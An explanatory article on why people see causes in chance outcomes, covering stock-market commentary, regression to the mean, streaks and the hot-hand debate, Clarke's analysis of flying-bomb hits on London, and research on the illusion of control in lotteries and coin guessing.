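# Why people want causes for chance events and accept explanations that comfort them

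## What does it mean to explain a random outcome?

People often give a definite cause for an event that depended heavily on chance. A patient wants to know why they fell ill, and supporters want to know why their team lost. Psychologists study this habit as part of research on judgement under uncertainty, while statisticians and economists ask how much of an outcome anyone could have explained. Stock markets are convenient for studying the question because journalists publish a reason for each day's movement, which researchers can compare with the prices.

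Friday 28 August 2026 was an ordinary example. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by 0.25%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower after Fed chair's Jackson Hole remarks* (2026), investors were reacting to a speech by Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), which Wall Street took as a hint of higher interest rates. This is plausible, since higher rates make bonds more attractive and shares less so, and short-term bond yields did rise that day.

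Around midday in New York, however, the index had been flat. In *US stocks drift after expectations rise for the Fed to hike rates*, the Associated Press reporter Stan Choe mentioned the same expectation of higher rates. Eighty minutes later the index was down 0.3%, and Choe gave the same reason in *US stocks drift lower after expectations rise for the Fed to hike*. The reason may have been right both times, since investors can take a while to digest a speech and other news can offset it for an hour. But a reason that fits both a flat market and a falling one does not settle why the market fell.

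### Random outcomes can have causes

A random outcome is one that nobody could have predicted from the information available beforehand, whether or not it had physical causes. A tossed coin's speed and spin determine how it lands, but the result is random for the person calling heads or tails, who cannot measure them. Similarly, even if Warsh's speech caused the share index to fall, the fall was random for an investor who, on Thursday evening, knew neither what Warsh would say nor how other investors would react.

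Randomness in this sense depends on what a person knows. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the victims could not foresee but the planners could. What counts as random can also change as knowledge grows. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) point out in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that astronomers could at one time attribute a planet's departures from its predicted orbit to noise, and later to another planet that nobody had yet seen.

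Finding a cause afterwards is therefore different from predicting the outcome. A post-hoc explanation, made after the outcome is known, need not be wrong. Air-crash investigators often get the cause right because they collect evidence that can rule out the alternatives. Journalists writing an evening market report rarely have that kind of evidence, or the time to look for it.

It also helps to ask how much a proposed cause accounts for. The usual measure is the share of variance explained, written R², which is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that a set of factors accounts for:

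R² = 1 − (variance left over once the factors are taken into account) ÷ (total variance)

R² runs from 0, where the factors explain none of the variation, to 1, where they explain all of it. In an invented example, daily returns on an index have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1%, which falls to 0.9% after allowing for each day's interest-rate news. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the leftover variance is 81% of the total and R² is 0.19. Interest-rate news would matter in this market, but 81% of the variation would come from something else. Economists have estimated this share for real markets.

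R² describes a long run of days, so we can't use it to work out how many of the 19 points the S&P 500 lost on 28 August were due to Warsh. "Explained" means only that the factor and the outcome vary together. Shiffrin and colleagues cite an example from 1886, in which fever was common where people took a lot of quinine because they took it against fever. Quinine consumption would "explain" a good share of the variance in fever without causing any fever.

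### Regression to the mean

When scores depend partly on luck, a very high or low score tends to be followed by one closer to average. This happens so regularly that people mistake it for the effect of something they did. Suppose a test score is the sum of skill and luck, which vary equally from person to person and are unrelated to each other. If someone scores 20 points above average, the best guess is that 10 of those points came from skill and 10 from good luck. The skill will carry over to the next test, but the new luck is as likely to be bad as good, so the best forecast for the second score is 10 points above average. Likewise, someone who scored 20 points below average should come up to about 10 below.

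This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when luck contributed to them. For two tests with the same spread, and a roughly straight-line relation between them, the rule is:

expected second deviation from average = r × first deviation from average

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. If skill and luck contribute equally to the scores, r is 0.5.

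No force drags the high scorers down, as running the comparison backwards shows. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton found that the children of tall parents were, on average, shorter than their parents, and that the parents of tall children were, on average, shorter than their children. A change in diet between the generations might explain one of these findings, but hardly both.

Even people with statistical training miss the effect. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972; journal version 1973), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky told 108 graduate students in psychology that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was the sum of a true score and a random error. They asked the students for an upper and a lower limit for the true score. The population average is 100, so a score of 140 probably contains some good luck, and the limits should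 be centred below 140. Of the 108 students, 73 centred them on 140, 24 centred them lower, and 11 centred them higher.

The best-known case comes from the Israeli Air Force. In the mid-1960s Daniel Kahneman told a group of flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. According to a book by the journalist Justin Fox, quoted in Farrell's *Mean and Regressive* (2010), a veteran instructor replied that cadets praised for a clean manoeuvre generally did worse on the next attempt. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, the instructors complain only about praise. In the fuller account in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they had also noticed that trainees usually improved after harsh criticism of a rough landing, and they concluded that punishment helps and praise does harm.

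Regression to the mean alone would produce everything the instructors saw. Exceptionally smooth and exceptionally rough landings are both partly due to luck, so the next landing will tend to be closer to the trainee's usual standard whatever the instructor says. Because instructors praise good landings and criticise bad ones, a worse landing usually follows praise and a better one usually follows criticism. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that in life generally, by chance alone, people are mostly rewarded for punishing others and punished for rewarding them.

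*Moving the mean with feedback* (Linder, 2016) retells how Kahneman answered the instructor. He drew a chalk target on the floor and had each officer turn his back to it and throw two coins at it. Officers whose first throw landed far from the target generally did better on the second, and those whose first throw landed close generally did worse, although nobody had praised or criticised anyone.

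The coins show that the pattern can arise without any feedback, but criticism could still have had a real effect on the pilots in addition to the regression. Kahneman and Tversky published no landing scores. To test for an effect, the instructors would have had to criticise some rough landings, picked at random, say nothing about the others, and compare the pilots' next landings in the two groups.

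When Kahneman and Tversky put the flight-school problem to their graduate students, none mentioned regression. The students suggested instead that praise might not work on pilots, or might make them overconfident. Shiffrin and colleagues write that scientists, too, still regularly give causal explanations for patterns that regression produced.

### How much a stated reason tells anyone

The instructors never saw what happened after a bad landing that nobody criticised. Readers of market news also lack a comparison. They read an explanation on the day the market falls, but do not count the days when the market rose and the same explanation would have been just as true.

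The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone hasn't seen the closing prices and thinks the market was equally likely to have fallen or risen. A friend mentions that "investors feared higher interest rates". If, hypothetically, a reporter could write those words on 80% of falling days and 70% of rising days, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.14. The odds that the market fell move from 1 to 1 to about 1.14 to 1, and the probability from 50% to about 53%, so the person has learned almost nothing about which way the market went. If the words had suited 80% of falling days but only 10% of rising days, the ratio would have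 been 8 and the probability would have risen to about 89%.

The percentages are invented, but shares do sometimes rise on days when traders are worried about interest rates. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) describes 2 December, when traders were almost certain of a rate rise the following week. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 0.63% and the S&P 500 slipped by 0.04%. Reporters can also cite worries other than rates. For a fall on 14 August, The Straits Times' *S&P 500 ends lower as investors weigh data, Middle East tensions* (2026) mentioned weak retail sales, tensions in the Middle East and a drop in the shares of Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. With so many worries to choose from, a reporter can usually find one that fits the direction the market moved.

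Three short market notes from the financial website 24/7 Wall St. linked different patterns of decline to interest rates. On 11 August, the main indexes all fell by nearly the same amount, and *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.36% as All Three Major Indexes Fall* (2026) took the evenness as a sign that investors were rethinking interest rates. On 20 August, the Dow fell further than the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite, and *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.75% as Rate-Hike Fears Grip the Market* (2026) took this as a sign that interest rates were driving the market. On 28 August, technology shares fell further, and *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.26% as Nasdaq Leads the Afternoon Slide* (2026) gave the same interpretation.

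These patterns cannot all be evidence for the same cause. When both indexes fall, either they fall about equally, or the Dow falls more, or the Nasdaq does. The probabilities of these patterns must add up to 1 whether or not investors are worried about rates, so if the worry makes one pattern more likely, it must make another less likely. Interest rates may have moved the market on all three days, but bond prices would be better evidence of that.

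A reason with a likelihood ratio near 1 can make people's judgments worse, even though it should leave their beliefs unchanged. Kahneman and Tversky found this effect in an experiment with descriptions of engineers and lawyers. They told 85 participants that a group of 100 professionals contained 30 engineers, and told 86 others that it contained 70. Everyone read about Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked, a sketch that the researchers had written to reveal nothing about his profession. Both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. Yet when the researchers asked, after all the sketches, about a member of the group with no description, people answered 30% or 70%, according to the number they had been given. In Dick's case, they ignored that number, the only useful information they had. The experiment used personality sketches rather than market news, but it gives some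 reason to think that an empty explanation can leave a reader worse off than no explanation.

### The narrative fallacy, and three claims inside it

Taleb gave the habit its popular name, the narrative fallacy, in *The Black Swan* (2007). It means turning a series of facts into a causal story that the facts do not support. In a passage quoted on the *narrative fallacy* page of LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning, Taleb writes that people have a limited ability to look at facts "without weaving an explanation into them". He says explanations usefully tie facts together and make them easier to remember, but can go wrong when they make people feel they understand more.

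Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments shows how easily this happens. They gave 114 graduate students a sketch of a fictional student, Tom W., who was orderly and rather mechanical, with little sympathy for others but a deep moral sense. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. The researchers then revealed that Tom was training to teach handicapped children, and asked for a theory connecting his personality with his career. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate, though the students had little faith in the kind of test it was based on. Most based their explanations on the same sketch, for instance on Tom's moral sense. Hindsight bias, the feeling that one could have predicted an outcome, can make such explanations even more convincing.

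The narrative fallacy is rather imprecise as a scientific hypothesis. *Why You're Stuck in a Narrative*, a LessWrong post, suggests that it may get little attention because it is a mixture of several simpler biases, or because controlled studies of it are difficult. The term tends to cover at least three claims: that people see causes in noise, that they find the absence of a cause unpleasant, and that they choose among possible causes by how each one makes them feel.

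Any of these could be true without the others. The flight instructors saw a cause in random variation, but nothing in the story suggests that chance upset them. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of such errors doesn't involve feelings. In their account, people expect an outcome to resemble the evidence they have, so they expect a brilliant landing to be followed by another. A gambler may hate losing to chance and still know the odds. And fear of higher interest rates is not an obviously comforting explanation for someone with savings.

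To show that people see causes in noise, a researcher needs data from a process known to be random, such as coin tosses or computer-generated prices, so that any cause a participant reports is a mistake. Testing whether the lack of a cause is unpleasant instead requires comparing how people feel when they are told that an event happened by chance with how others feel when they are given a cause for the same event. The event must be equally bad for both groups.

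Showing that people believe an explanation *because* it comforts them is harder. The researcher must offer explanations that the evidence supports equally well but that differ in how they feel. If the comforting one is also simpler or more familiar, people may prefer it for that reason instead. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest in an essay that a satisfying explanation can keep some scientists from looking deeper, but they did not test this. A scientist might also feel satisfied because they have already judged the explanation to be good, in which case the feeling did not cause the judgement.

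## Why does chance so often look like a pattern?

People see causes in random data partly because they misjudge what random data look like. They expect the results to be well mixed, so when the same result comes up several times in a row, it seems to need a reason.

Streaks are ordinary in chance events. In only 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting the same side at least five times in a row is about 46%. *Your Brain Looks for ‘Winning Streaks’ Everywhere*, an opinion article in Scientific American, describes 51 coin tosses in which one stretch of nine contained a single head and, soon afterwards, six tosses out of seven came up heads. If heads were baskets and tails were misses, a basketball player with that record would seem to have gone cold and then hot.

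Psychologists measure how well mixed a sequence is by its alternation rate, written p(a):

p(a) = number of changes from one result to the next ÷ (number of results − 1)

A sequence's alternation rate is the share of steps at which the symbol changes, so it is 0 for XXXXXX and 1 for X0X0X0. A fair coin is as likely to change as to repeat, so a long series of tosses has a rate of about 0.5. But people tend to associate randomness with rates of 0.6 or 0.7, according to *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2015). *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness* (Yu, Gunn and colleagues, 2018) calls this expectation of too many alternations a pervasive bias.

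The Scientific American article gives the example of two basketball players who each take 21 shots and make 11. Player A switches between making and missing 10 times out of a possible 20, and player B switches 14 times. Most people think B's record looks more random, although A's more closely resembles a series of coin flips.

Tversky and Kahneman traced the error to what they called belief in the law of small numbers, the expectation that even a small sample will look much like the population it came from. Because a coin lands heads about half the time over many tosses, people expect roughly half heads in any handful of tosses, and so they expect few long runs of heads or tails.

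### One kind of streak, two opposite expectations

After four reds at roulette, many gamblers feel that black is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result from a random device makes the other result more likely. After a basketball player scores four times in a row, many fans expect a fifth, which is called belief in the hot hand. The two sequences may look identical when written down, yet people draw opposite conclusions from them.

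Fischer and Savranevski looked for the difference in what people think produced the sequence. They showed 26 students 36 sequences of Xs and Os, with alternation rates from 0.05 to 0.9, and asked them to imagine a source for each. The students wrote 936 descriptions, of which the researchers kept 848. Almost all of these fell into four kinds:

| Imagined source | Example | Share of descriptions |
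|---|---|---|
| Human performance | A basketball player's hits and misses | 34% |
| Traits and preferences | Students choosing yoga or salsa | 28% |
| Chance devices | Red and black at roulette | 23% |
| Periods and processes | Rainy and sunny days in winter | 13% |

In three further experiments, the researchers named possible sources and asked 450 other students which had produced each sequence. The more a sequence alternated, the more readily students attributed it to a chance device and the less readily to something like the weather. Both tendencies held up well whatever the other options were.

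Students were less consistent in their judgments about human performance. When they had to decide whether a player or a coin had produced each sequence, they attributed the streaky ones to the player, as expected if they believed in the hot hand. But when the choice was between a player and an unspecified "other" source, they attributed the sequences that alternated more to the player. So people don't seem to have a fixed idea of how streaky human performance is, and may think of it as streaky mainly when they compare it with chance.

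The same person can expect one kind of streak to end and another to continue. Fischer and Savranevski describe an earlier experiment by Ayton and Fischer in which participants bet on the colours of a simplified roulette wheel and rated their confidence. After a run of one colour, participants tended to bet on the other, but after a run of correct guesses, they grew more confident about the next one. They treated the colours as a matter of chance and their guessing as a matter of skill, even though both runs came from the same spins.

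Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, propose that both expectations come from what observers think produces the outcomes and how firmly they believe the probability is fixed. They compared a mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal and a financial market. A market can resemble either of the other two. After five days of gains, someone who thinks of a share as a performer may expect more, while someone who thinks of it as a roulette wheel may feel that a fall is due.

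### Is the hot hand real?

Expecting a streak to continue is a mistake only if the streak is random. For about thirty years, most researchers thought basketball streaks were random. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported finding no hot hand in professional games or in an experiment with college players. They called belief in it "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

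The experiment matters most because in a game, a player who has just scored may face tighter defence or attempt harder shots. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University shoot from a distance at which each should score about half the time, and nearly all took 100 shots. On average, players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Averaged player by player, the gap was about 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

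In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found an error in this comparison that almost everyone had missed. If a player has no hot hand, the expected gap is below zero.

Their simplest example uses three tosses of a fair coin. Someone writes down every toss that comes straight after a head, and then works out what share of those tosses were heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

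| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences allow the calculation, and the average of their shares is:

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%

Each toss is independent of the one before. The middle column contains eight tosses, and four of them are heads, as one would expect. The average is lower because it gives each *sequence* the same weight, however many tosses it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail. Heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences, so averaging by sequence gives them too little weight.

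*The hot hand in the wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2022) illustrates this another way, with a player who has made exactly 10 of 20 shots. If we pick one of the hits at random, only 9 hits remain among the other 19 shots, so the chance that the next shot is a hit is 9/19, or about 47%.

The bias shrinks in longer sequences but grows when the researcher looks for longer streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player with no hot hand who makes half of 100 shots should have a shooting percentage about 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. When they corrected each Cornell player's figure for this bias, allowing for the player's accuracy and number of shots, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13. A 13-point gap is about the difference between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season.

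The same arithmetic could make a market forecaster look skilled. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that a forecaster who predicts a reversal after every streak of rises or falls can expect a success rate above 50% over, say, three months, even if prices move at random. In the three-toss example, predicting tails after each head gives an average success rate of 7/12. But the forecaster would make no money from even bets on these predictions, because the wrong ones are concentrated in the sequences with the most predictions.

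It is less certain how common the hot hand is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the Cornell data with tests that avoid the bias. They also found that the shooting was not entirely random, but this result depended on one player out of 26. That player missed the first nine shots, soon made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row. They also considered three other controlled experiments, including one by Miller and Sanjurjo with repeated sessions, and concluded that measuring how far players in general depart from randomness would take much more data.

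In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) drew a firmer conclusion from four controlled shooting experiments, including repeated sessions over six months. They found strong evidence of a hot hand, both across the experiments and in the same players over time. Expert observers could also predict which shooters would get the hottest.

Evidence from real games is mixed. Pelechrinis and Winston studied 153 NBA players over two seasons and estimated the difficulty of each shot from factors such as its distance and the nearest defender. At least 24 players did better than expected after a made shot, when chance alone would have produced about eight. But the average player did worse than expected, by 1.4 percentage points after one made shot and 2.7 after three. Even the players who seemed to have a hot hand may just have been exploiting a weak defender.

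So it is no longer right to say, as Stephan Lewandowsky does in the Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand*, that there is no evidence of a hot hand. The remaining argument is whether people exaggerate it. Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, accepts the correction but thinks they do. In the 1985 study, people expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a gap of 8 percentage points. In later studies with more data, the real gap was 2 percentage points or less. The bias does not affect these figures, because the researchers compared only the first and second shots of a pair.

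Simonsohn's other evidence comes from bets that the Cornell players placed before each shot. Making one shot had a correlation of 0.40 with betting on the next and 0.05 with actually making it. Miller and Sanjurjo replied that the bets are weak evidence of what the players believed. A player whose estimate rises from 49.9% to 50.1% might switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit, though the belief has hardly changed. Simonsohn doubts that people bet in such an all-or-nothing way. The free-throw figures avoid this problem and make it likely that people overestimate streakiness, at least in free throws.

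### The flying bombs on London

Random events form clusters in space as well as runs in time. During the Second World War, Londoners developed theories about where German bombs were landing and why. In 1946, the actuary R. D. Clarke published a test of the pattern using data on V-1 flying bombs, which were small pilotless aircraft. Some accounts wrongly say that he studied V-2 rockets.

Clarke divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each. There were 537 hits, or an average of 0.93 per square. If each bomb was equally likely to land in any square, regardless of where the others fell, the counts should follow the Poisson distribution:

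probability of k hits in a square = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of hits per square, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Multiplying each probability by 576 gives the expected number of squares:

| Hits in the square | Squares expected by chance | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
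| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

The match is very close. If the bombs did fall at random, differences at least this large would turn up about 88% of the time. Yet the totals imply that one square took seven hits and 229 took none. Anyone living in the square hit seven times could easily have believed that the Germans were aiming at it.

Clarke had chosen an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant. The test therefore shows only that the clusters within this area needed no explanation beyond chance, not that all of London was equally dangerous.

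Apophenia is a common name for seeing meaningful connections between unrelated things. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term in a 1958 work on the early stages of schizophrenia, in which such connections can become delusions. Writers now apply the term to much milder cases, and psychologists have tested whether a loss of control makes people more prone to apophenia. But a Londoner who noticed a cluster of bombs saw a real cluster, and may have been wrong only in supposing that it had a special cause.

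### What people learn from lucky guesses

Basketball shots and flying bombs both leave some room for a real cause, but tosses of a fair coin leave almost none. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments in which more than 12,000 people were asked to predict five tosses. Two experiments used an ordinary American quarter, and the others used a virtual coin on a screen. The researchers did not rig anything. In a group of about 1,000 people, some 30 could be expected to get all five right by chance and another 30 to get all five wrong.

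Participants then said how many of 20 further tosses they would predict correctly. The right answer is 10, however well they guessed before. But in all five experiments, people who had guessed well expected to do better than people who had guessed badly. Each extra correct guess raised the score they expected by 0.67 to 1.20. In three of the experiments, participants also chose a bet on their next five guesses, and the luckier ones chose riskier bets.

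Bad luck affected expectations more than good luck did. Very lucky participants often expected only slightly more than 10 correct guesses, while very unlucky ones expected clearly fewer than 10. This difference was greater with the virtual coin, perhaps because unlucky participants suspected that someone had tampered with it. With the real coin, extreme results did not make people doubt that the tosses were random, yet their expectations still followed their luck.

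Understanding probability helped only a little. Participants who answered all four questions about probability correctly still raised their expected score by 0.5 to 0.6 for each success. The effect was stronger among people who had switched between heads and tails than among those who always guessed the same side. Roberts and colleagues suggest that switching makes it easier to see a false connection between one's actions and the outcome.

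The experiments also complicate the usual account of the gambler's fallacy. Participants showed signs of it from one toss to the next. But when some of them simply watched five tosses and estimated how many heads would come up in 20 more, those who had seen more heads expected more heads. People can apparently feel that tails is due on the next toss and still conclude that the coin favours heads.

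### Seeing a pattern as a reasonable inference

These findings may make people look hopeless at judging chance. The cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum take a kinder view. On their account, which *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* develops, a person who asks whether something looks random is weighing up what could have produced it. The measure is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

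apparent randomness of X = log [P(X if the process is random) ÷ P(X if the process is regular)]

A fair coin is as likely to produce eight heads in a row as any other particular sequence of eight flips, such as HTTHTHHT, with a probability of 1/256 in each case. But a two-headed coin would produce eight heads every time and the mixed sequence never. Eight heads look less random because another process explains them well, and no similar alternative explains the mixed sequence.

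Whether to *believe* in the other process depends on how likely it was beforehand. If one coin in 10,000 is two-headed, eight heads raise the probability that this coin is two-headed from 0.01% to only about 2.5%. If a cheat is supplying the coins and one in ten is two-headed, the same eight heads raise it to about 97%. A person can reason well from the tosses and still reach the wrong conclusion by starting with a poor estimate of how common cheats are.

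This approach can even explain why people prefer too much alternation. Suppose the only alternative to chance is a streaky process, like the weather, whose result changes 30% of the time. Player A's record, with 10 changes out of a possible 20, is then about 6 times as probable under chance as under the streaky process. Player B's record, with 14 changes, is about 170 times as probable. B's shots are therefore stronger evidence against streakiness, even though they look no more like typical coin tosses than A's. If people mostly meet streaky processes in daily life, they can reasonably treat alternation as a sign of chance.

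The coin guessers are harder to excuse. Among the people who only watched, each extra head in five tosses raised the number of heads they expected in the next 20 by 0.87. A standard Bayesian calculation gives the same increase for someone whose only earlier knowledge of the coin was 18 tosses, nine of them heads. Most adults have far better reason than that to think a coin is fair. The coin in this experiment was virtual, so a little suspicion was sensible, but people also inferred too much from tosses of the real quarter.

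The Bayesian account can make almost any judgement look rational after the fact if researchers are free to choose people's starting beliefs. To test it properly, researchers need to measure those beliefs separately, or estimate them from how often streaky and random processes occur in people's lives, and then predict which sequences people will call random.

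## Do people believe they control chance events?

The lucky coin guessers studied by Roberts and colleagues expected more success, and in most of the experiments they also gave more of the credit to skill. In one experiment, participants wrote down advice on predicting the tosses, and those who had guessed well were more confident that their advice would help someone else.

People can overestimate their influence over an outcome, especially one due to chance. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for this in a 1975 paper. She argued that people fall into the illusion when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, which can happen when they make a choice, get involved in the game, compete with someone or find the game familiar.

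### Langer's lottery tickets

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that 27 people chose their own card and 26 took the one the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

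Another of Langer's experiments tested the effect of involvement. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who learned them all at once.

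People may ask more for a ticket they chose without believing it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two other reasons for the higher price. The buyer may like the player on the card. People also expect to feel more regret if they sell a winning ticket they picked than if they sell one they were given. Regret might also explain some of the refusals to exchange tickets, although the more involved participants did say they were more confident of winning. Roberts and colleagues add that none of Langer's 1975 measures gave a probability to compare with the true odds.

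Other researchers had trouble repeating Langer's results. In a 1995 paper quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and three colleagues reported four failed attempts and said they knew of no published replication of the football-card experiment in social psychology or decision theory. Clark and Wohl write that Robert Ladouceur's group in Quebec had also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice.

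The published experiments as a whole appeared to give more support to the illusion of control. Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, combined the results of many experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). At that size, about 73% of the people in the condition meant to produce the illusion would score above the average of the comparison group. But the experiments measured the illusion in such different ways that Stefan and David thought they might not all concern the same phenomenon. Averaging also cannot correct a faulty measure, and the average will be too high if researchers left experiments that failed to show the illusion unpublished.

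### Early wins at guessing coins

Langer and Roth (1975) asked people to call 30 coin tosses while the coin was in the air. They fixed the results in advance so that everyone would be right 15 times. One group got 10 of the first 15 tosses right and 5 of the last 15, a second group had the reverse, and a third had its correct calls spread throughout. The first group rated its ability to predict tosses higher than the other groups rated theirs.

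Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and the original sequences. Both groups had guessed 15 tosses correctly, but early winners estimated their score about 1.5 higher than late winners estimated theirs. Early winners also expected to guess 5.7 more of the next 100 tosses correctly than late winners did. The largest effect was 0.49 standard deviations, compared with an earlier average of 0.89 for experiments of this type, which came from only four studies with 312 participants in total.

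The replication is weaker evidence for an illusion of control than it may seem. The researchers compared early and late winners on five questions, so they set a strict threshold. Only the difference in remembered correct guesses passed it, and someone who remembers 15 successes as 17 isn't necessarily claiming any power over the coin. Participants also rated how good they were at predicting tosses, which is closer to Langer's idea. Early winners rated themselves 6 points higher out of 100, but that difference did not pass the threshold. The five answers combined showed a clearer effect, but the researchers decided to combine them only after seeing the data.

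*Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as successful and a second one, from 2022, as mixed. Early winners in the second attempt also rated their ability to predict tosses higher. Early success probably raises people's opinion of their guessing, but by less than the older studies suggested.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski and colleagues tested whether choosing an option makes people feel more likely to win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis later. They had expected a robust effect.

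In the first experiment, participants either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a scale from 1 to 9, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice also made no reliable difference when the researchers used a coloured roulette wheel or made the odds hard to work out.

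In two experiments that used identical-looking chocolates instead of lotteries, choosing a chocolate did not make people expect to enjoy it more. Of 152 further participants who could either choose a chocolate or receive a random one, 69% preferred a random one.

To check whether these measures could detect an effect, the researchers gave some participants a choice that affected their chance of winning, and the bets did respond to this real control. When the six numbers had chances of winning from 10% to 60%, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20 cents. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

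A small difference appeared in the next four experiments, when the researchers hid a $1 prize in one of several boxes and asked for a probability:

| Boxes | True chance | Estimate for a chosen box | Estimate for an assigned box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| Three | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| Four | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Three, with a statement that the chances were equal | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

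The gaps are only 2 to 4 percentage points, and most people had no illusion. Depending on the experiment, 76% to 85% of participants estimated their own box's chance correctly.

### Choosers who already had a favourite

Klusowski and colleagues argue that some people already think one box is luckier and then choose it. Even these small gaps therefore don't show that choosing a box changed anyone's mind.

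Suppose 30 people out of 100 believe that the middle box of three has a 50% chance of winning and the others 25% each. The remaining 70 think that all three are equally likely to win. If everyone may choose, the 30 believers take the middle box, and the average estimate for a person's own box is:

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 33.3% = 38.3%

If the researcher assigns boxes at random, the believers get each box equally often. Their average estimate is then (50% + 25% + 25%) ÷ 3, or 33.3%, which is also the average for the whole group. Choosers appear 5 points more optimistic, although nobody has changed their beliefs.

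To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at the estimate each person gave for whichever box they thought most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, this estimate should go up afterwards. In the last two experiments, they asked some people before any selection, others after they had chosen, and others after the computer had assigned a box:

| Experiment | Before selection | After choosing | After assignment |
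|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

Participants' estimates were no higher after choosing. Before any selection, 33% of participants in one experiment and 26% in the other gave the boxes unequal chances, even though the researchers had told them the chances were equal.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave unequal chances was 22.0% after choosing, 22.2% after assignment and 20.7% before selection. When they compared people who had chosen a box with people who had been given one, the likelihood ratio was 50 in favour of choice having no effect.

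Superstition was a much better predictor. Participants answered 11 questions about topics such as fate, horoscopes and the number 13, and each extra point on this scale raised the odds of giving unequal chances by about 9%. Compared with people who did not gamble, high-risk gamblers were also more likely to give unequal chances, while recreational gamblers with no signs of a problem were less likely. These are correlations, so they do not show whether superstition leads people into problem gambling.

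### What is left of Langer's claim

Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they think Klusowski and colleagues may have attacked a simplified version of Langer's theory. People who play real lotteries often pick family birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it is less likely to come up. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that the game is more than chance.

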